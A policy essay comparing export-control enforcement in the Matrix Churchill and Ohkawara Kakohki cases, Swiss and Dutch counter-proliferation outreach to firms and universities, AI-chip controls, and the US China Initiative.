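In March and May 1990 the West German authorities told Customs that Matrix Churchill's tools were going to Iraq for military use. Investigators visited the company in June and found signs of offences in its records. The Department of Trade and Industry (DTI) had granted the licences, but Customs brought the prosecutions. *Prosecution by Government Agencies* (Harwood, 1996) sets out this division of work.

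Customs asked about the risks of prosecuting before it brought charges. Just before its first visit, it learned that the intelligence services had a source in the company, and after the arrests it learned that the source was Henderson. The intelligence service concerned replied that this was no reason to spare him prosecution. In October 1990 Customs warned the DTI that the defendants might claim ministers had encouraged manufacturers to "cloud the truth". DTI officials worried about exposing ministers to questioning and about protecting intelligence sources, but agreed to put the evidence to a barrister. He saw a reasonable prospect of convictions, and in February 1991 Customs charged Henderson and two colleagues.

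### The trial

The prosecution argued that the machines, tooling and computer programs formed a package specially designed for military purposes. If the jury rejected that argument, the prosecution would rely on the programs and some of the tooling alone.

Four ministers signed public interest immunity certificates, asking the court to keep documents from the defence on the grounds that disclosure would harm the public interest. The judge read the papers and ordered the release of those on policy. He first withheld the intelligence papers, then released edited versions after hearing what Henderson's defence would be. In all, the defence received a further 634 pages.

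Clark began his evidence on 4 November 1992 by repeating his written statement, but changed his account under cross-examination. By the next day he in effect accepted that the association might well have inferred that licence applications need not state the real use, and that a "clerk" would have rejected any application that mentioned a military use. He also admitted having been "economical with the actualité". The prosecution could hardly maintain that the company had deceived the DTI if a DTI minister had hinted that he did not want the truth on the form. Its barrister advised stopping the case, and on 9 November the judge directed the jury to acquit all three men.

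### What Scott found

The government asked a senior judge, Sir Richard Scott, to investigate. His February 1996 report covered export licensing and prosecutions as well as the trial. The Cabinet Office's *Improvements in Intelligence Handling* (1996), a press release issued the same day, acknowledged his finding of "systemic failures" in how departments handled intelligence and cited reforms already made.

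William Waldegrave, a Foreign Office minister, agreed to let Matrix Churchill's licence applications through. Scott concluded that he would have refused if he had known what the intelligence showed about the intended use. Scott also found that nobody outside the intelligence agencies knew that people inside the company were talking to them. The officials assessing Matrix Churchill's paperwork therefore did not know that the government could have checked it with people who worked there.

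Customs also mishandled an intelligence report of 13 October 1989 about the exports for which Henderson later stood trial. Investigators saw the report at the time but missed its significance. Customs destroyed its copy in a routine clear-out in May 1990, a month before investigators visited the factory, and nobody remembered the report when lawyers searched for documents to give the defence.

Scott severely criticised Customs' competence but did not find a plot to convict innocent men. Customs stressed in its *Statement by the Chairman of Customs and Excise* (1996) that he had found no impropriety in how it brought the case, and in *Disclosure of Documents to the Defence* (1996) that he had found no deliberate withholding of relevant papers. *Unsound advice and inadequate briefings* (Dyer, Beavis and colleagues, 1996) reported that he criticised Customs for briefing its senior barrister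 inadequately, and the barrister for trying to keep information from the defence.

### Whether a hot dryer is a disinfected dryer

Ohkawara Kakohki, a company in Yokohama with about 90 employees, makes spray dryers, which turn liquid into fine powder. Food companies use them to make milk powder and instant coffee. A weapons programme could use one to turn a bacterial culture into a powder that people could inhale.

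Japan put spray dryers on its control list in 2013 to implement an agreement among the Australia Group of supplier states. A dryer is controlled if it meets three conditions, according to the *Commentary on the Legal Interpretation Portion of the Tokyo High Court Judgment* (2025) from CISTEC, a Japanese organisation that helps exporters with export-control rules. The dryer must evaporate between 0.4 and 400 kilograms of water an hour. It must be able to make particles of 10 micrometres or less, or need only a small change of parts to do so. And the operator must be able to sterilise or disinfect the inside without taking the machine apart.

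The third condition exists because a weapons plant would reuse the same dryer and would have to kill any germs left inside between batches without exposing its workers. The Australia Group's definition of disinfection requires germ-killing chemicals. The Japanese rule used *sakkin*, which means killing germs and, as microbiologists told the court, has no fixed scope. A ministry circular added to the ambiguity by explaining sterilisation and *sakkin* together, as something an operator could achieve with chemicals or by physical means such as steam.

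The Tokyo police read the rule broadly. They held that the company needed a licence if running the dryer empty with its heater on produced enough dry heat to kill even one of the listed organisms. Ohkawara answered that the rule did not cover its dryers because they had no means of disinfecting the inside with chemicals and would not contain leftover powder.

### The investigation

The police began investigating in May 2017. From October they consulted the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), which issues export licences and had written the rule. The Tokyo Metropolitan Police's *Problems in the Police Investigation and Measures to Prevent Recurrence* (2025) reports that ministry officials objected early on that the rule's key word had no clear definition and that the rule might cover only machines with automatic cleaning. The officials also wanted tests with spore-forming bacteria,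 which are hard to kill with heat. The police planned instead to show that *E. coli* died.

In August 2018 METI replied that the dryer appeared to need a licence, assuming the material the police had supplied was accurate. The reason for the ministry's change of position is disputed. Ohkawara alleged that the head of the police's Public Security Bureau had pressured the ministry, and an officer testified to the same effect. The police reviewers concluded that this had not happened, after the officer told them he had no clear basis for the claim. The High Court did accept the accuracy of police memos recording the ministry's early doubts.

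Ohkawara's staff were unusually cooperative. Police searched the company in October 2018 and began voluntary interviews that December. Of the more than 50 employees they questioned, about half discussed killing germs with dry heat, and a fair number thought that running the dryer hot and empty would kill ordinary bacteria. Several said that some parts never got hot enough. In January 2019, Shizuo Aishima, an adviser to the company, named the measuring ports and the inspection window as such parts.

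One more temperature test would have settled the point. The High Court found that officers had suggested one, but the head of the squad saw no need for it. He later told the reviewers that he might have dismissed the employees' remarks as excuses. Another officer deliberately misled a director, Junji Shimada, about the meaning of *sakkin* and got him to sign a statement that appeared to admit the offence. After the arrest, Shimada asked the same officer to correct a second statement. The officer pretended to do so and had him sign it uncorrected.

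### Arrest, death and withdrawal

On 11 March 2020 police arrested Aishima, Shimada and the company's president, Masaaki Ohkawara, over a dryer sent to China in 2016. In May they arrested the men again over another sent to South Korea in 2018. Ohkawara and Shimada spent almost a year in custody. According to *The Ohkawara Kakohki Case* (Hamamoto, 2026), doctors diagnosed Aishima with stomach cancer in October 2020, and judges refused all seven of his requests for bail. He died in February 2021, aged 72.

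Prosecutors dropped the charges on 30 July 2021, shortly before the first hearing, because they now doubted that the law covered the dryers. According to Hamamoto, the defence's tests had found that some places where powder collects reached only about 35 degrees. Hamamoto works for a firm that sells export-control software, and his article relies largely on press reports for these events.

The company, the two surviving men and Aishima's family sued. In December 2023, the Tokyo District Court ordered the national and Tokyo governments to pay ¥160 million in damages (The Japan Times, 2023). The court held the arrests unlawful because the police had skipped the extra temperature test, but it accepted the police's reading of the rule because they had checked it with METI.

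The Tokyo High Court went further in May 2025, holding that a ministry's interpretation of a law is not final and that courts should read an unclear criminal provision narrowly so that people can predict what is forbidden. It found that the 2013 amendment was meant only to carry out the Australia Group agreement, so *sakkin* meant disinfection with chemicals. The judges did not call the investigators' reading wholly unreasonable, but they ruled the arrests unlawful because the police had skipped the test and had gone ahead without reconsidering their reading after METI questioned it.

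The Tokyo High Court raised the damages to about ¥166 million ($1.15 million). It held the national government, which is legally responsible for the prosecutors, jointly liable for ¥149 million of the ¥151 million due to the company. Neither government appealed.

### The official reviews

The national police, the Tokyo police and the Supreme Public Prosecutors Office published reviews in August 2025. The Tokyo reviewers interviewed 47 current and former officers. They found that reports to the bureau's leaders had become a formality and that successive heads of the responsible section had not briefed one another properly. The section head at the time of the arrests apparently never heard about METI's doubts. One squad member had testified that the case was fabricated and that its leaders acted out of personal ambition. The reviewers did not reach that conclusion, but they described a team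 in which junior officers thought it useless to object.

According to Hamamoto, the Tokyo police disciplined 19 people, counting retirees who would otherwise have been disciplined. The prosecutors admitted that they had misread the rule but did not discipline the prosecutor in charge. Tsuyoshi Takada, a lawyer for the company, called the lack of any punishment for prosecutors a "very serious problem" in an Asahi Shimbun report reposted as *Ohkawara Kakohki* (2025).

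In January 2026 the Tokyo audit office recommended that the police recover money from three officers (*Results of a Residents' Audit Request*, 2026). The auditors found two senior officers grossly negligent for failing to run the extra temperature test, but not for keeping to the disputed interpretation. They found that the third officer had acted intentionally in the unlawful interrogation.

### Two different errors

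The British government knew enough to stop the exports, but the knowledge was scattered, so the right remedy was to distribute intelligence better. A minister who had seen the intelligence could have refused the licences, keeping the tools in the Midlands and leaving nothing to prosecute.

The Tokyo investigators had heard METI's objections and the employees' remarks about cold spots, which should have stopped them. Consultation between the agencies even made the error harder to correct, because METI's answer depended on material from the police, and the police and prosecutors then cited that answer to defend the arrests.

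CISTEC's *Reports of the National Police Agency and Supreme Public Prosecutors Office* (2025) explains that the national police and the prosecutors now promise to work more closely with METI on the meaning of export rules. This will help only if a ministry official who has doubts can delay an arrest, because in 2017 the officials expressed their doubts clearly and the investigation still continued.

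### Do firms stop reporting?

Firms have reason to conclude from these cases that helping the government may not protect them from prosecution. Henderson's work for intelligence came out in open court and did not spare him a trial. Two other British engineering companies, Sheffield Forgemasters and Walter Somers, had a stronger complaint, because they had contacted the government in 1988 about orders that proved to be linked to an Iraqi "supergun", a giant cannon. A prosecution followed anyway, and it also failed.

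There is little evidence of a lasting effect in Britain. Salisbury's finding about fear of prosecution did not isolate the effect of these trials, and Bowen's more favourable view of British firms came about two decades later. Neither source shows how many firms received a suspicious order and discarded it without reporting it.

There is some evidence that Japanese companies kept talking to the ministry, at least about the rules. In November 2023, and again a year later, a CISTEC committee of company specialists asked METI to seek clearer definitions from the Australia Group. They pointed out that the list has more than 100 organisms, including those that cause anthrax and plague. An ordinary manufacturer cannot lawfully or safely obtain these to prove that its machine fails to kill them. Under the police reading, a manufacturer could be guilty of a crime if its dryer killed one listed organism,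 even if it failed to kill several others. The specialists wanted a test based on the designers' intent, which an exporter can check from the machine's structure and materials.

Within days of the High Court judgment, METI announced that it would clarify the rule. According to Hamamoto, an amendment that took effect in November 2025 replaced *sakkin* with *shōdoku*, the ordinary word for disinfection, and limited it to chemical methods. The amendment took effect more than four years after prosecutors dropped the charges.

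Asking for a better rule is much safer for a company than telling the police about a customer. Testing whether the Ohkawara case discouraged Japanese companies from reporting would require the number of suspicious enquiries they passed to METI or the police before and after 2021. CISTEC's commentary on the judgment doesn't give those numbers, and without them the claim that the case had this effect is only an opinion. The number of police visits to companies would not settle the question either, because managers can meet with officers without telling them anything.

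The opinion is plausible, though, because Ohkawara's employees answered questions freely and the police used the answers that suited them. A lawyer advising the next manufacturer would probably tell its staff to say less. The case may also make firms wary of seeking advice, because the High Court found that the police first suspected Ohkawara after making enquiries at CISTEC. CISTEC says that it had no part in the investigation and that the people described as its staff in the court papers are company specialists it retains as outside advisers, but this may not reassure an exporter who is unsure whether a product is controlled.

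Hamamoto advises companies to record why they decided a product needed no licence. A good record would help a firm under suspicion, but it gives the government no information about who is trying to buy the product.

### The case for prosecuting

Customs had good reasons to pursue Matrix Churchill. The machines were for making munitions, the company had stated otherwise in its applications, and Iraq invaded Kuwait two months after the first visit to the factory. Customs also argued that informants are not immune from prosecution. If they were, a dishonest exporter could protect himself by meeting an intelligence officer a few times a year without mentioning his own sales.

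The Japanese authorities also had serious arguments. The national government said that the Australia Group agreement does not bind its members and that they may control more than it requires. It also argued that workers in protective suits could operate a dryer that leaked, so a weapons programme might still want one without built-in containment. Prosecutors saw no reason to depart from the ministry's reading when no court had ruled on it. The Tokyo government added that police who suspect illegal exports of equipment for biological weapons cannot drop the matter just because a few officials are cautious. The High Court rejected the broad reading but hesitated to say that the police had acted unlawfully merely by basing an investigation on it.

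Companies can also ignore officials' advice if there are no credible penalties. More seminars would not have stopped H+H Metalform from lying on its permit applications. But the threat of penalties works best when a company can see what it has to change. Leybold could see that from the welders found in Iraq. Ohkawara had much less guidance, because the wording of the export rule was unclear and METI had published no method for testing a dryer against it.

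METI could have told the company what it thought the rule required. The High Court saw no sign that the ministry had ever guided exporters or acted against them based on the investigators' reading of the rule. The dryer for South Korea left Japan on 21 February 2018, nine months after the police opened their investigation and four months after they began discussing such machines with METI. A letter telling Ohkawara to apply for a licence could have held back that shipment, and if the company had ignored the letter, prosecutors would have had a much clearer case.

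## How the Swiss and Dutch services run both tracks

Matrix Churchill got its export licences partly because the officials assessing its applications did not know what the intelligence agencies knew. In Switzerland and the Netherlands, the intelligence services that secretly track foreign buyers also warn the companies those buyers are likely to approach. Other authorities use information from the services to decide on licences and bring prosecutions.

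### Prophylax

In 2004, the Swiss domestic intelligence service started Prophylax, a programme of visits and advice for companies and research institutes. The Federal Intelligence Service (FIS), formed in 2010 by merging the domestic and foreign services, now runs it in Switzerland and Liechtenstein. Its legal basis is one sentence in Article 6(6) of the Swiss Federal Assembly's *Federal Act on the Intelligence Service*, which gives the FIS the task of running programmes to inform people about threats to internal or external security. The Act lists the spread of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and of the goods needed to make them, among these threats.

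The cantons, the member states of the Swiss federation, share the work, and their officers can reach a small toolmaker more easily than an official from Bern can. Each canton must name an authority to work with the FIS, which sends it assignments in writing, or orally if the matter is urgent. Swissinfo's *Firms warned to watch out for foreign spies* describes an early stage of this outreach, when the Federal Police Office had contacted more than 100 firms it thought most at risk and was asking cantonal police forces to visit others.

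*Prophylax*, the Swiss Federal Intelligence Service's 2019 brochure on the programme, explains why officers approach companies. A seller usually cannot tell what a buyer from a country of concern really intends, but only the seller has the expertise to judge whether the quantity and specifications of an order fit the buyer's declared use. In 2019 the countries of concern were Iran, North Korea, Pakistan and Syria.

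The brochure covers the export rules, the methods of covert buyers and the signs that reveal them. Some buyers set up a small company for one transaction and close it afterwards. Others divide a purchase into orders too small to attract attention, or look for a substitute that is not on the control lists. Covert buyers seek out suppliers with little export experience, especially small and medium-sized ones.

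A sales clerk or packer could notice many of the warning signs without knowing anything about weapons. A customer might ask for seaworthy packaging on a delivery within Europe, want the goods held in a customs warehouse, or ask the company to finish a project that a different supplier began. A customer might also send employees to Switzerland for training when it would make more sense to train them where the machine will be installed. None of these signs proves anything, and the brochure advises companies to check the ordering, transport and payment arrangements together.

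Its own examples give little detail. One photograph shows a compressor, with a caption explaining that, according to "certain indications", similar Swiss-made compressors were to be used in Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme. Another shows an electronic measuring instrument with much the same caption. Neither includes a date, an account of the order or any information on whether the goods left the country. An engineer learns from them that ordinary-looking equipment can matter, but not what the maker could have spotted.

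The brochure also has more pages on espionage than on covert purchases, with advice on passwords, hotel safes and borrowed USB sticks. Companies probably welcome this advice because it protects their own secrets, and it gives an officer an easier reason to visit than export control would. But it also divides the manager's attention between the two subjects during a visit.

### Technopol

Universities have their own version, called Technopol. Its December 2022 brochure, the Swiss Federal Intelligence Service's *Academia as a Target*, deals mainly with intangible transfers. Academic institutions do only minimal background checks on new students and scientists because they mostly want to know whether the person can do the work. If a researcher later passes controlled knowledge to a foreign authority, the institution may be liable under export control law.

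The FIS considers applied research especially exposed, including in mechanical engineering, aerospace, materials science and information technology. It advises universities to identify their critical departments, restrict access to data, and appoint someone in management as the contact for export control. It also suggests that security managers at different institutions form a network and tell one another about incidents, which would help if the same applicant tried several laboratories.

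Some of the brochure's indicators are specific enough to be useful. One is a doctoral student who shows little interest in the research but asks for broad access to current projects. Another is a visiting scientist whose language skills do not match the CV. A third is a student who changes subject after arrival. Swiss authorities check the intended course of students from countries of concern before issuing a visa, and a student could get around this check by applying for a harmless subject and switching later.

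Other indicators are a normal part of academic life, such as requests for research collaboration, visits by foreign doctoral students and attendance at conferences on dual-use technology. Reporting all of these would overwhelm the FIS, but a department that learned to ignore them might ignore the other indicators as well. The brochure calls them only possible indicators, but it does not rank them.

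One case study shows how warning signs can work together. A European physics professor on civilian space projects employed a Chinese guest researcher who said she came from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a civilian body. On a social network, she gave a military research institute as her contact address and mentioned an article she had written on the precision of anti-satellite weapons. She also asked him many questions about military uses of his field. He ended the collaboration. It is unclear from the published account whether he told anyone. Without a report, the next professor she approached would not have known what he had found.

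### What happens to a Swiss report

Both brochures give the same instructions. A company or university that suspects something should save the evidence and emails, and contact the FIS or the cantonal police. The FIS then analyses the information and guarantees to handle the case discreetly. Neither brochure commits the FIS to telling the company what it found or whether to ship the order.

The FIS may accept a report from anyone and ask for more information. Article 23 of the Act requires it to tell people that their answers are voluntary, except when its officers are working under a cover story. To counter a specific proliferation threat, however, the FIS can require information from anyone who carries goods commercially or arranges the transport, even if the manufacturer has declined to discuss the order.

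Customs and the authorities that license controlled goods must also supply information to the FIS, and must report specific and serious threats without waiting for a request. The FIS must inform other agencies of intelligence relevant to their work while protecting its sources. On paper, these duties address the failure that Scott found in Britain, but they cannot ensure that an official will recognise that a drawing in one file belongs with an application in another.

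If voluntary answers are not enough, the FIS can apply to tap telephones, attach tracking devices or secretly search a warehouse. The president of the responsible division of the Federal Administrative Court decides within five working days. The defence minister must then clear the operation after consulting the foreign and justice ministers. Each authorisation lasts at most three months, though the court can extend it. The FIS may therefore be advising a company while also watching its customer or a warehouse they both use.

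The law also limits how discreet the FIS can be. If the FIS obtains information that could help to prosecute an offence, it must make that information available to the responsible authorities while protecting its sources. However, it must disclose the identity of a human source living in Switzerland to prosecutors if they suspect that person of an offence they must pursue on their own initiative. This exception matters to any manager with doubts about past sales, because the Act defines a human source broadly enough to include a person who simply gives the FIS information.

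This rule prevents a dishonest exporter from gaining immunity by offering occasional tips, which was the danger British Customs saw in the Henderson case. It also gives an honest manager a reason to call a lawyer before calling the FIS. Swissinfo reported that companies that had been spied on rarely told the authorities, because they feared for their reputation and share price. A company that may have broken export law also has to fear prosecution.

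### The Dutch unit

The Dutch civilian service, the AIVD, and its military counterpart, the MIVD, run a joint counter-proliferation unit. Dutch outreach is about as old as the Swiss programme. In 2003, the AIVD was already offering companies and scientific institutions a paper on the methods of covert buyers.

The unit investigates how countries of concern try to obtain Dutch goods and knowledge. In its annual report for 2025, the AIVD (2026) says that Iranian and Russian purchasing has priority. Because of sanctions, buyers now also route orders through the United Arab Emirates, Turkey, Kazakhstan and China. Most companies notice the risk when an enquiry comes from Iran but are less likely to notice it when the same enquiry comes from Turkey, so a warning about transit countries is more useful than another warning about Iran. The AIVD names these countries in public, which British officials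 avoided doing when Salisbury studied their outreach.

When intelligence requires action, a Dutch service sends an official report, called an *ambtsbericht*, to an authority with the power to act. Onno Eichelsheim, then director of the MIVD, described the practice in a 2017 interview. According to NL Times' *Netherlands a 'supermarket' for countries building weapons of mass destruction*, dozens of people worked in the unit and sent the ministry many dozens of official reports a year, for example on refusing export licences. The licensing authority decides whether to refuse a licence, and the intelligence officers give it a reason to doubt the end user on the form.

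The authorities can stop goods without proving that anyone committed a crime. This is easiest when the exporter has applied for a licence. For an unlisted item, the government first has to invoke a catch-all control.

The services can also send official reports to prosecutors. In a passage on extremists in the armed forces, the MIVD calls this a serious step, taken only when national security is at stake. Published figures suggest that prosecution is the less common route for suspicious exports too. DutchNews.nl's *Dutch have instigated 30 probes into exports which could make WMDs* (2018) reports that ministers told parliament of 30 criminal investigations since 2012. That is about five a year, compared with the many dozens of official reports that Eichelsheim mentioned. Nearly all the completed investigations had led to convictions, although the ministers gave no details. This could mean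 that investigators choose cases well or that they pursue only the easiest ones.

The interview was part of the outreach. Eichelsheim thought Dutch companies were not alert enough, and ministers later said he had spoken publicly to warn them. He mentioned small firms that sell ball bearings or heat-resistant materials, and gave an example of a suspicious offer that a company could recognize without technical knowledge, in which a customer offers a million euros for chemicals that cost half as much on the European market.

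### From a consulate in Bonn to a Dutch university

The services seldom publish a whole case, from the first lead to the action that followed. The Technopol brochure gives one of the fullest accounts, which concerns knowledge rather than equipment. Germany's domestic intelligence service was watching a diplomat at the Russian consulate general in Bonn, whom it had identified as an officer of Russia's foreign intelligence service. Once a month the officer met a foreign physicist in Aachen, near the Dutch border, and gave him money.

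The physicist did research at a Dutch university and drove to Germany for each meeting. After he was arrested in 2014 on suspicion of passing on confidential research, the university opened an internal investigation and withdrew his accreditation. The Dutch justice ministry declared him a danger to national security and cancelled his visa.

Nothing in this account suggests that the university had noticed him. An awareness visit might have made his colleagues more careful, but they were unlikely to see his monthly drives to Aachen. He was discovered only because the German service already had the Russian officer, a diplomat, under surveillance. The two men had been meeting regularly by the time of the arrest, and cancelling a visa cannot recover what the physicist may have handed over.

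An equipment purchase offers more chances to intervene, since the goods have to pass through a seller, a forwarder and a border. But the Dutch services publish even less about these purchases. The AIVD and MIVD report that in 2025, working with customs and foreign intelligence services, they "a number of times" kept countries of concern from obtaining equipment for technical research related to weapons of mass destruction. Neither service names the equipment or the countries, or says whether the sellers had alerted the authorities.

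### What a service may tell a company

Secrecy about sources is one reason for such vagueness, but the law also limits what officers can say. Under Article 62 of the Swiss Act, the FIS may give personal data to a private party only if the person concerned has agreed, if disclosure is indisputably in that person's interest, if it is necessary to avert a serious and immediate danger, or if the FIS needs to do so to justify a request for information.

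The first condition is no help with the man in Dubai who wanted eight vacuum pumps. The second is doubtful, because the pumps might contribute to a weapon years later. The third could allow an officer to name him, because asking a pump maker whether he has been in touch means giving his name. The pump maker will infer that he is under suspicion, but the question seems to be lawful if the officer really wants the answer. A circular that sent his name to every pump maker in Switzerland would be harder to defend. The article does not restrict warnings about products, routes or methods, which helps to explain why brochures are full of them.

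Dutch law is less settled. The AIVD and MIVD want to exchange more information with private companies, mainly about cyber attacks. In February 2025 the CTIVD, which reviews whether the two services obey the law, told parliament that this cooperation lacked a legal basis. The government promised public policy rules for early 2026 and more detailed provisions in a new intelligence law. Until that law is in force, officers who want to give companies specific information have to work out what they may share from rules written for other situations.

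Companies also have difficulty using the information they receive. The AIVD shares threat information in classified documents and in public ones such as its annual report, but a small manufacturer without security clearance gets only the public ones. In 2025 the AIVD found that high-tech companies and leading research institutions were often sufficiently aware of the threat but had trouble working out which of their own products or knowledge needed protection. Some responded with broad measures that were too expensive to be realistic. A service that could tell a company which component a foreign programme was short of would spare it much of that guesswork.

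Canada has moved furthest towards allowing this. Its intelligence service, CSIS, long had little authority to give companies, universities or provincial governments more than general warnings. Since June 2024, when Bill C-70 became law, CSIS has been able to disclose information to any person or organisation to build resilience against threats to Canada's security. CSIS must already have given the information to a relevant federal department, and the information may not include personal details about anyone in Canada, or about Canadians abroad, except the recipient.

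The change would help with a foreign broker who writes to a Canadian factory from Dubai. It would help less with a network like the one that bought inverters for Pakistan in 1980. Abdul Aziz Khan, who was part of that network, was a Canadian citizen living in Canada, so CSIS could not have used this power to give his name to the shops and factories that supplied him. The restriction is reasonable, because if an intelligence service names a local customer, the company will stop dealing with him even if the suspicion is wrong, and he may never learn why. But procurement networks use local buyers because sellers trust them.

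### AI chips in the latest assessments

This system is not well suited to advanced chips. In July 2025 the Swiss Federal Intelligence Service warned that Russia, Iran and North Korea were increasingly trying to obtain dual-use goods for their military and nuclear programmes through Switzerland. It named China and Russia among the main espionage threats. The government's threat report of May 2026 again listed proliferation among the dangers directly affecting the country, according to news.save.ch's *Switzerland's security environment has deteriorated considerably* (2026).

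The Dutch assessments give more detail about knowledge than about hardware. The AIVD reports that several states run intelligence operations to obtain Dutch expertise in fields such as semiconductors and quantum technology. The counter-proliferation chapters of the AIVD and MIVD reports do not mention AI chips. They describe China as both a transit country and a state that increasingly works with Russia, Iran and North Korea to obtain goods and knowledge for weapons of mass destruction. Iran is also seeking equipment abroad to repair the damage from the Israeli and American attacks of June 2025.

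The omission follows from how governments have defined the job. The Dutch unit looks for purchases that serve weapons of mass destruction and the missiles that carry them. The Swiss Act defines proliferation almost the same way. A server full of AI chips could fall within either definition if a missile laboratory wanted it for simulations. If a Chinese company wants it to train a commercial language model, the connection to such weapons is much weaker, even though American export rules may forbid the sale.

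Switzerland's FIS could include AI chips in a Prophylax talk, because its mandate to inform people covers security threats in general. But it can demand a forwarder's records only in response to a specific threat from a list that includes terrorism, espionage, illegal arms trading and proliferation, but not breaches of another country's chip controls. The FIS might therefore visit a Swiss trader who resold restricted servers and provide a brochure, but the trader might decline to answer questions.

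The services' methods would carry over to AI chips more easily than their legal mandates. A data centre operator could learn to question a new company with no technical staff and an implausible delivery address, just as a pump maker does. Governments would need to decide whether intelligence officers should do this work for chips, and under which legal definition. The quickest option would be to extend the definition of "proliferation" to all advanced computing, but that would give the services intrusive powers over a large and mostly lawful trade.

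### What the services count

The AIVD issued 56 official reports in 2023, 73 in 2024 and 93 in 2025, including 30 in 2025 with the MIVD. These totals cover everything from terrorism to espionage, and the AIVD gives no separate figure for suspicious purchases. The totals are also hard to reconcile with Eichelsheim's account of many dozens of reports a year from the counter-proliferation unit alone. That many would have made up most of the AIVD's 2023 total, unless the unit had become less active or the MIVD was issuing them. The MIVD's key figures for 2025 include no total for official reports.

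Eichelsheim refused to say how many purchases the services had blocked because the number would reveal the unit's capacity. That is a weak reason never to publish it, since both services already publish the exact number of taps they place (1,434 for the AIVD and 4,916 for the MIVD in 2025), which reveals at least as much about capacity. A foreign buyer would learn very little from a count of blocked purchases that covered several years and was published after a delay.

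Awareness is easier to discuss in public but hard to measure. Eichelsheim called companies insufficiently aware in 2017, and the AIVD now sees awareness rising among high-tech firms and leading institutions. This is encouraging, but the AIVD gives the advice itself and does not explain how it reached this judgement. The judgement also covers the organisations most likely to have a security department, and the report offers no comparable one for the small suppliers that covert buyers also approach.

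Outside oversight does not show whether outreach works. In the Netherlands, the TIB committee approves the most intrusive operations in advance, and the CTIVD committee examines whether the services have followed the law. Both tasks protect citizens, but neither committee has to find out whether a talk to exporters led anyone to refuse an order. Much of the Swiss evidence is also not publicly available, because the country's freedom of information law does not apply to documents about intelligence gathering.

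A service can double its visits, talks and brochures without preventing any more purchases. To measure the steps in between, it could count how many suspicious enquiries companies reported, how many of those led to an investigation, and how many ended in a refused licence or a cancelled order. The MIVD already publishes similar figures on possible threats to the armed forces. In 2025 it recorded 480 reports and signals of such threats, and 51 led to a fuller investigation. The same two figures for suspicious purchases would show whether companies were sending the counter-proliferation unit anything it could use.

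Like the American counts of suspicious contacts, those numbers could rise or fall for reasons unrelated to outreach. Since officers cannot visit every company at once, a better test would be to choose at random which small suppliers to visit first. An official could then pose as a front company and send the same dubious enquiry to visited and unvisited firms. If the visited firms reported it more often, that would show the visits had worked. The deception would annoy some companies, and the service would have to promise not to prosecute any that failed the test. Even so, it would learn more from fifty such enquiries than from counting another year's talks.

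## Prosecution, advice and screening at universities and academic AI groups

Switzerland's Technopol programme advises universities and leaves the decisions to them. The United States tried prosecuting academics, and the Netherlands has spent four years trying to add compulsory screening to its advice. Britain already vets many foreign researchers before they start work. These methods matter for artificial intelligence because academics publish much of their AI research, and most export controls do not cover published work. A government that wants to limit what leaves a university AI group therefore has to look at people, unpublished work and access to computers.

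### What the China Initiative prosecuted

In November 2018 the US Justice Department started the China Initiative to find and prosecute people who stole trade secrets or technology for China. Officials worried especially about "non-traditional collectors", meaning engineers, academics and students who gather information in the course of ordinary work. The department also wanted to educate universities about foreign influence on campus, according to *Two years of the DOJ's China Initiative*, an article from the American Society for Biochemistry and Molecular Biology.

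Many of the campus cases concerned undisclosed posts and funding rather than stolen secrets. Scientists who apply for federal grants must list their other posts and funding. If they leave out a Chinese university that pays them, prosecutors can charge them with fraud or false statements without showing that any technology reached China. Chinese talent programmes may offer a salary, a title and a custom-built laboratory, and joining one is not necessarily illegal.

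About a fifth of the initiative's indictments concerned economic espionage, and only three cases alleged that someone had passed secrets to Chinese agents. Of 77 known cases, 19 involved scientists suspected of joining the Thousand Talents Plan, China's best-known recruitment scheme. Prosecutors accused 14 of them of hiding Chinese ties from grant agencies, but accused none of those 14 of transferring American intellectual property. In a law review article comparing eleven academic defendants with industrial cases, Rowe also notes that the academics were not charged with espionage. Andrew Lelling, a former US attorney in Boston, said there were many disclosure cases because espionage cases take longer to investigate.

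Few of the cases had ended in convictions. By November 2020, the government counted three cases involving academics that had ended in conviction, none for economic espionage. A later count found eight convictions from 28 prosecutions. MIT Technology Review calculated in December 2021 that about a quarter of all defendants had been convicted, whereas federal prosecutors normally convict more than nine in ten. The two rates are not fully comparable, because some of the initiative's defendants were abroad and many cases were still open.

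Two failed prosecutions did the most damage on campuses. Police arrested Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), in January 2021 over undisclosed Chinese ties. MIT paid for his defence, and a colleague's letter supporting him soon had close to 200 signatures, according to The Wire China. Prosecutors dropped the charges a year later, after new information undermined their claim that he had been obliged to disclose those ties. In the other case, a jury deadlocked over whether Anming Hu of the University of Tennessee had hidden a Chinese post from the space agency NASA, and a judge acquitted him in September 2021.

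The initiative also won cases, including some of clear economic espionage. In December 2021, a jury convicted the Harvard chemist Charles Lieber of lying to investigators about his Chinese ties and failing to report income from a Chinese university. In Axios' *DOJ's China Initiative under scrutiny as cases fall apart*, the analyst Emily Weinstein argues that the Justice Department should have handled research integrity separately from espionage, and that labeling Lieber's case as espionage did more harm than good.

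The department dropped the name in February 2022 after a review and returned to its original emphasis on economic espionage and trade-secret theft. According to ASEE Prism (2022), prosecutors in two cases had by then asked the court to bar any mention of the initiative because they expected defence lawyers to use it to win sympathy.

### The department's defence

Matthew Olsen, the assistant attorney general who ended the initiative, said that genuine security concerns had driven the prosecutions and that he had seen no sign of bias in individual decisions. He objected to grouping the cases under one country's name, which he said had helped create a perception that the department applied a lower standard to people with ties to China.

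Officials had serious reasons for concern. The Washington Examiner's *China on campus* (2021) describes their argument that the Thousand Talents Plan exploited the openness of American universities to acquire advanced research. In January 2022, Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI, said that more than 2,000 of the bureau's investigations concerned Chinese government attempts to steal information and technology, according to a House Homeland Security Committee fact sheet (2025). But an investigation does not prove that a theft occurred, and Wray's figure covered companies as well as universities.

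A better argument for the disclosure cases is that a grant agency cannot judge whether a scientist's two jobs conflict if it does not know about the second. But this mainly justifies clear forms and withdrawing grants from people who lie on them. Congress moved in that direction in 2022, when it barred participants in "malign" foreign talent programmes from federal research awards. Prosecution still makes sense when someone has knowingly transferred controlled technology or lied to cover up a transfer.

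### Scientists who considered leaving

The sociologist Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese origin who held tenured or tenure-track posts at American universities, mostly in the months when the initiative was collapsing. Seventy-two per cent did not feel safe as academic researchers, and 61 per cent had thought about leaving the country. Of those who had held federal grants, 45 per cent now wanted to avoid applying for them. People who felt afraid may have been more likely to answer, and the survey has no comparable figures from before 2018. The researchers also traced the addresses scientists gave on their papers and found that moves from the United States to China had risen steadily.

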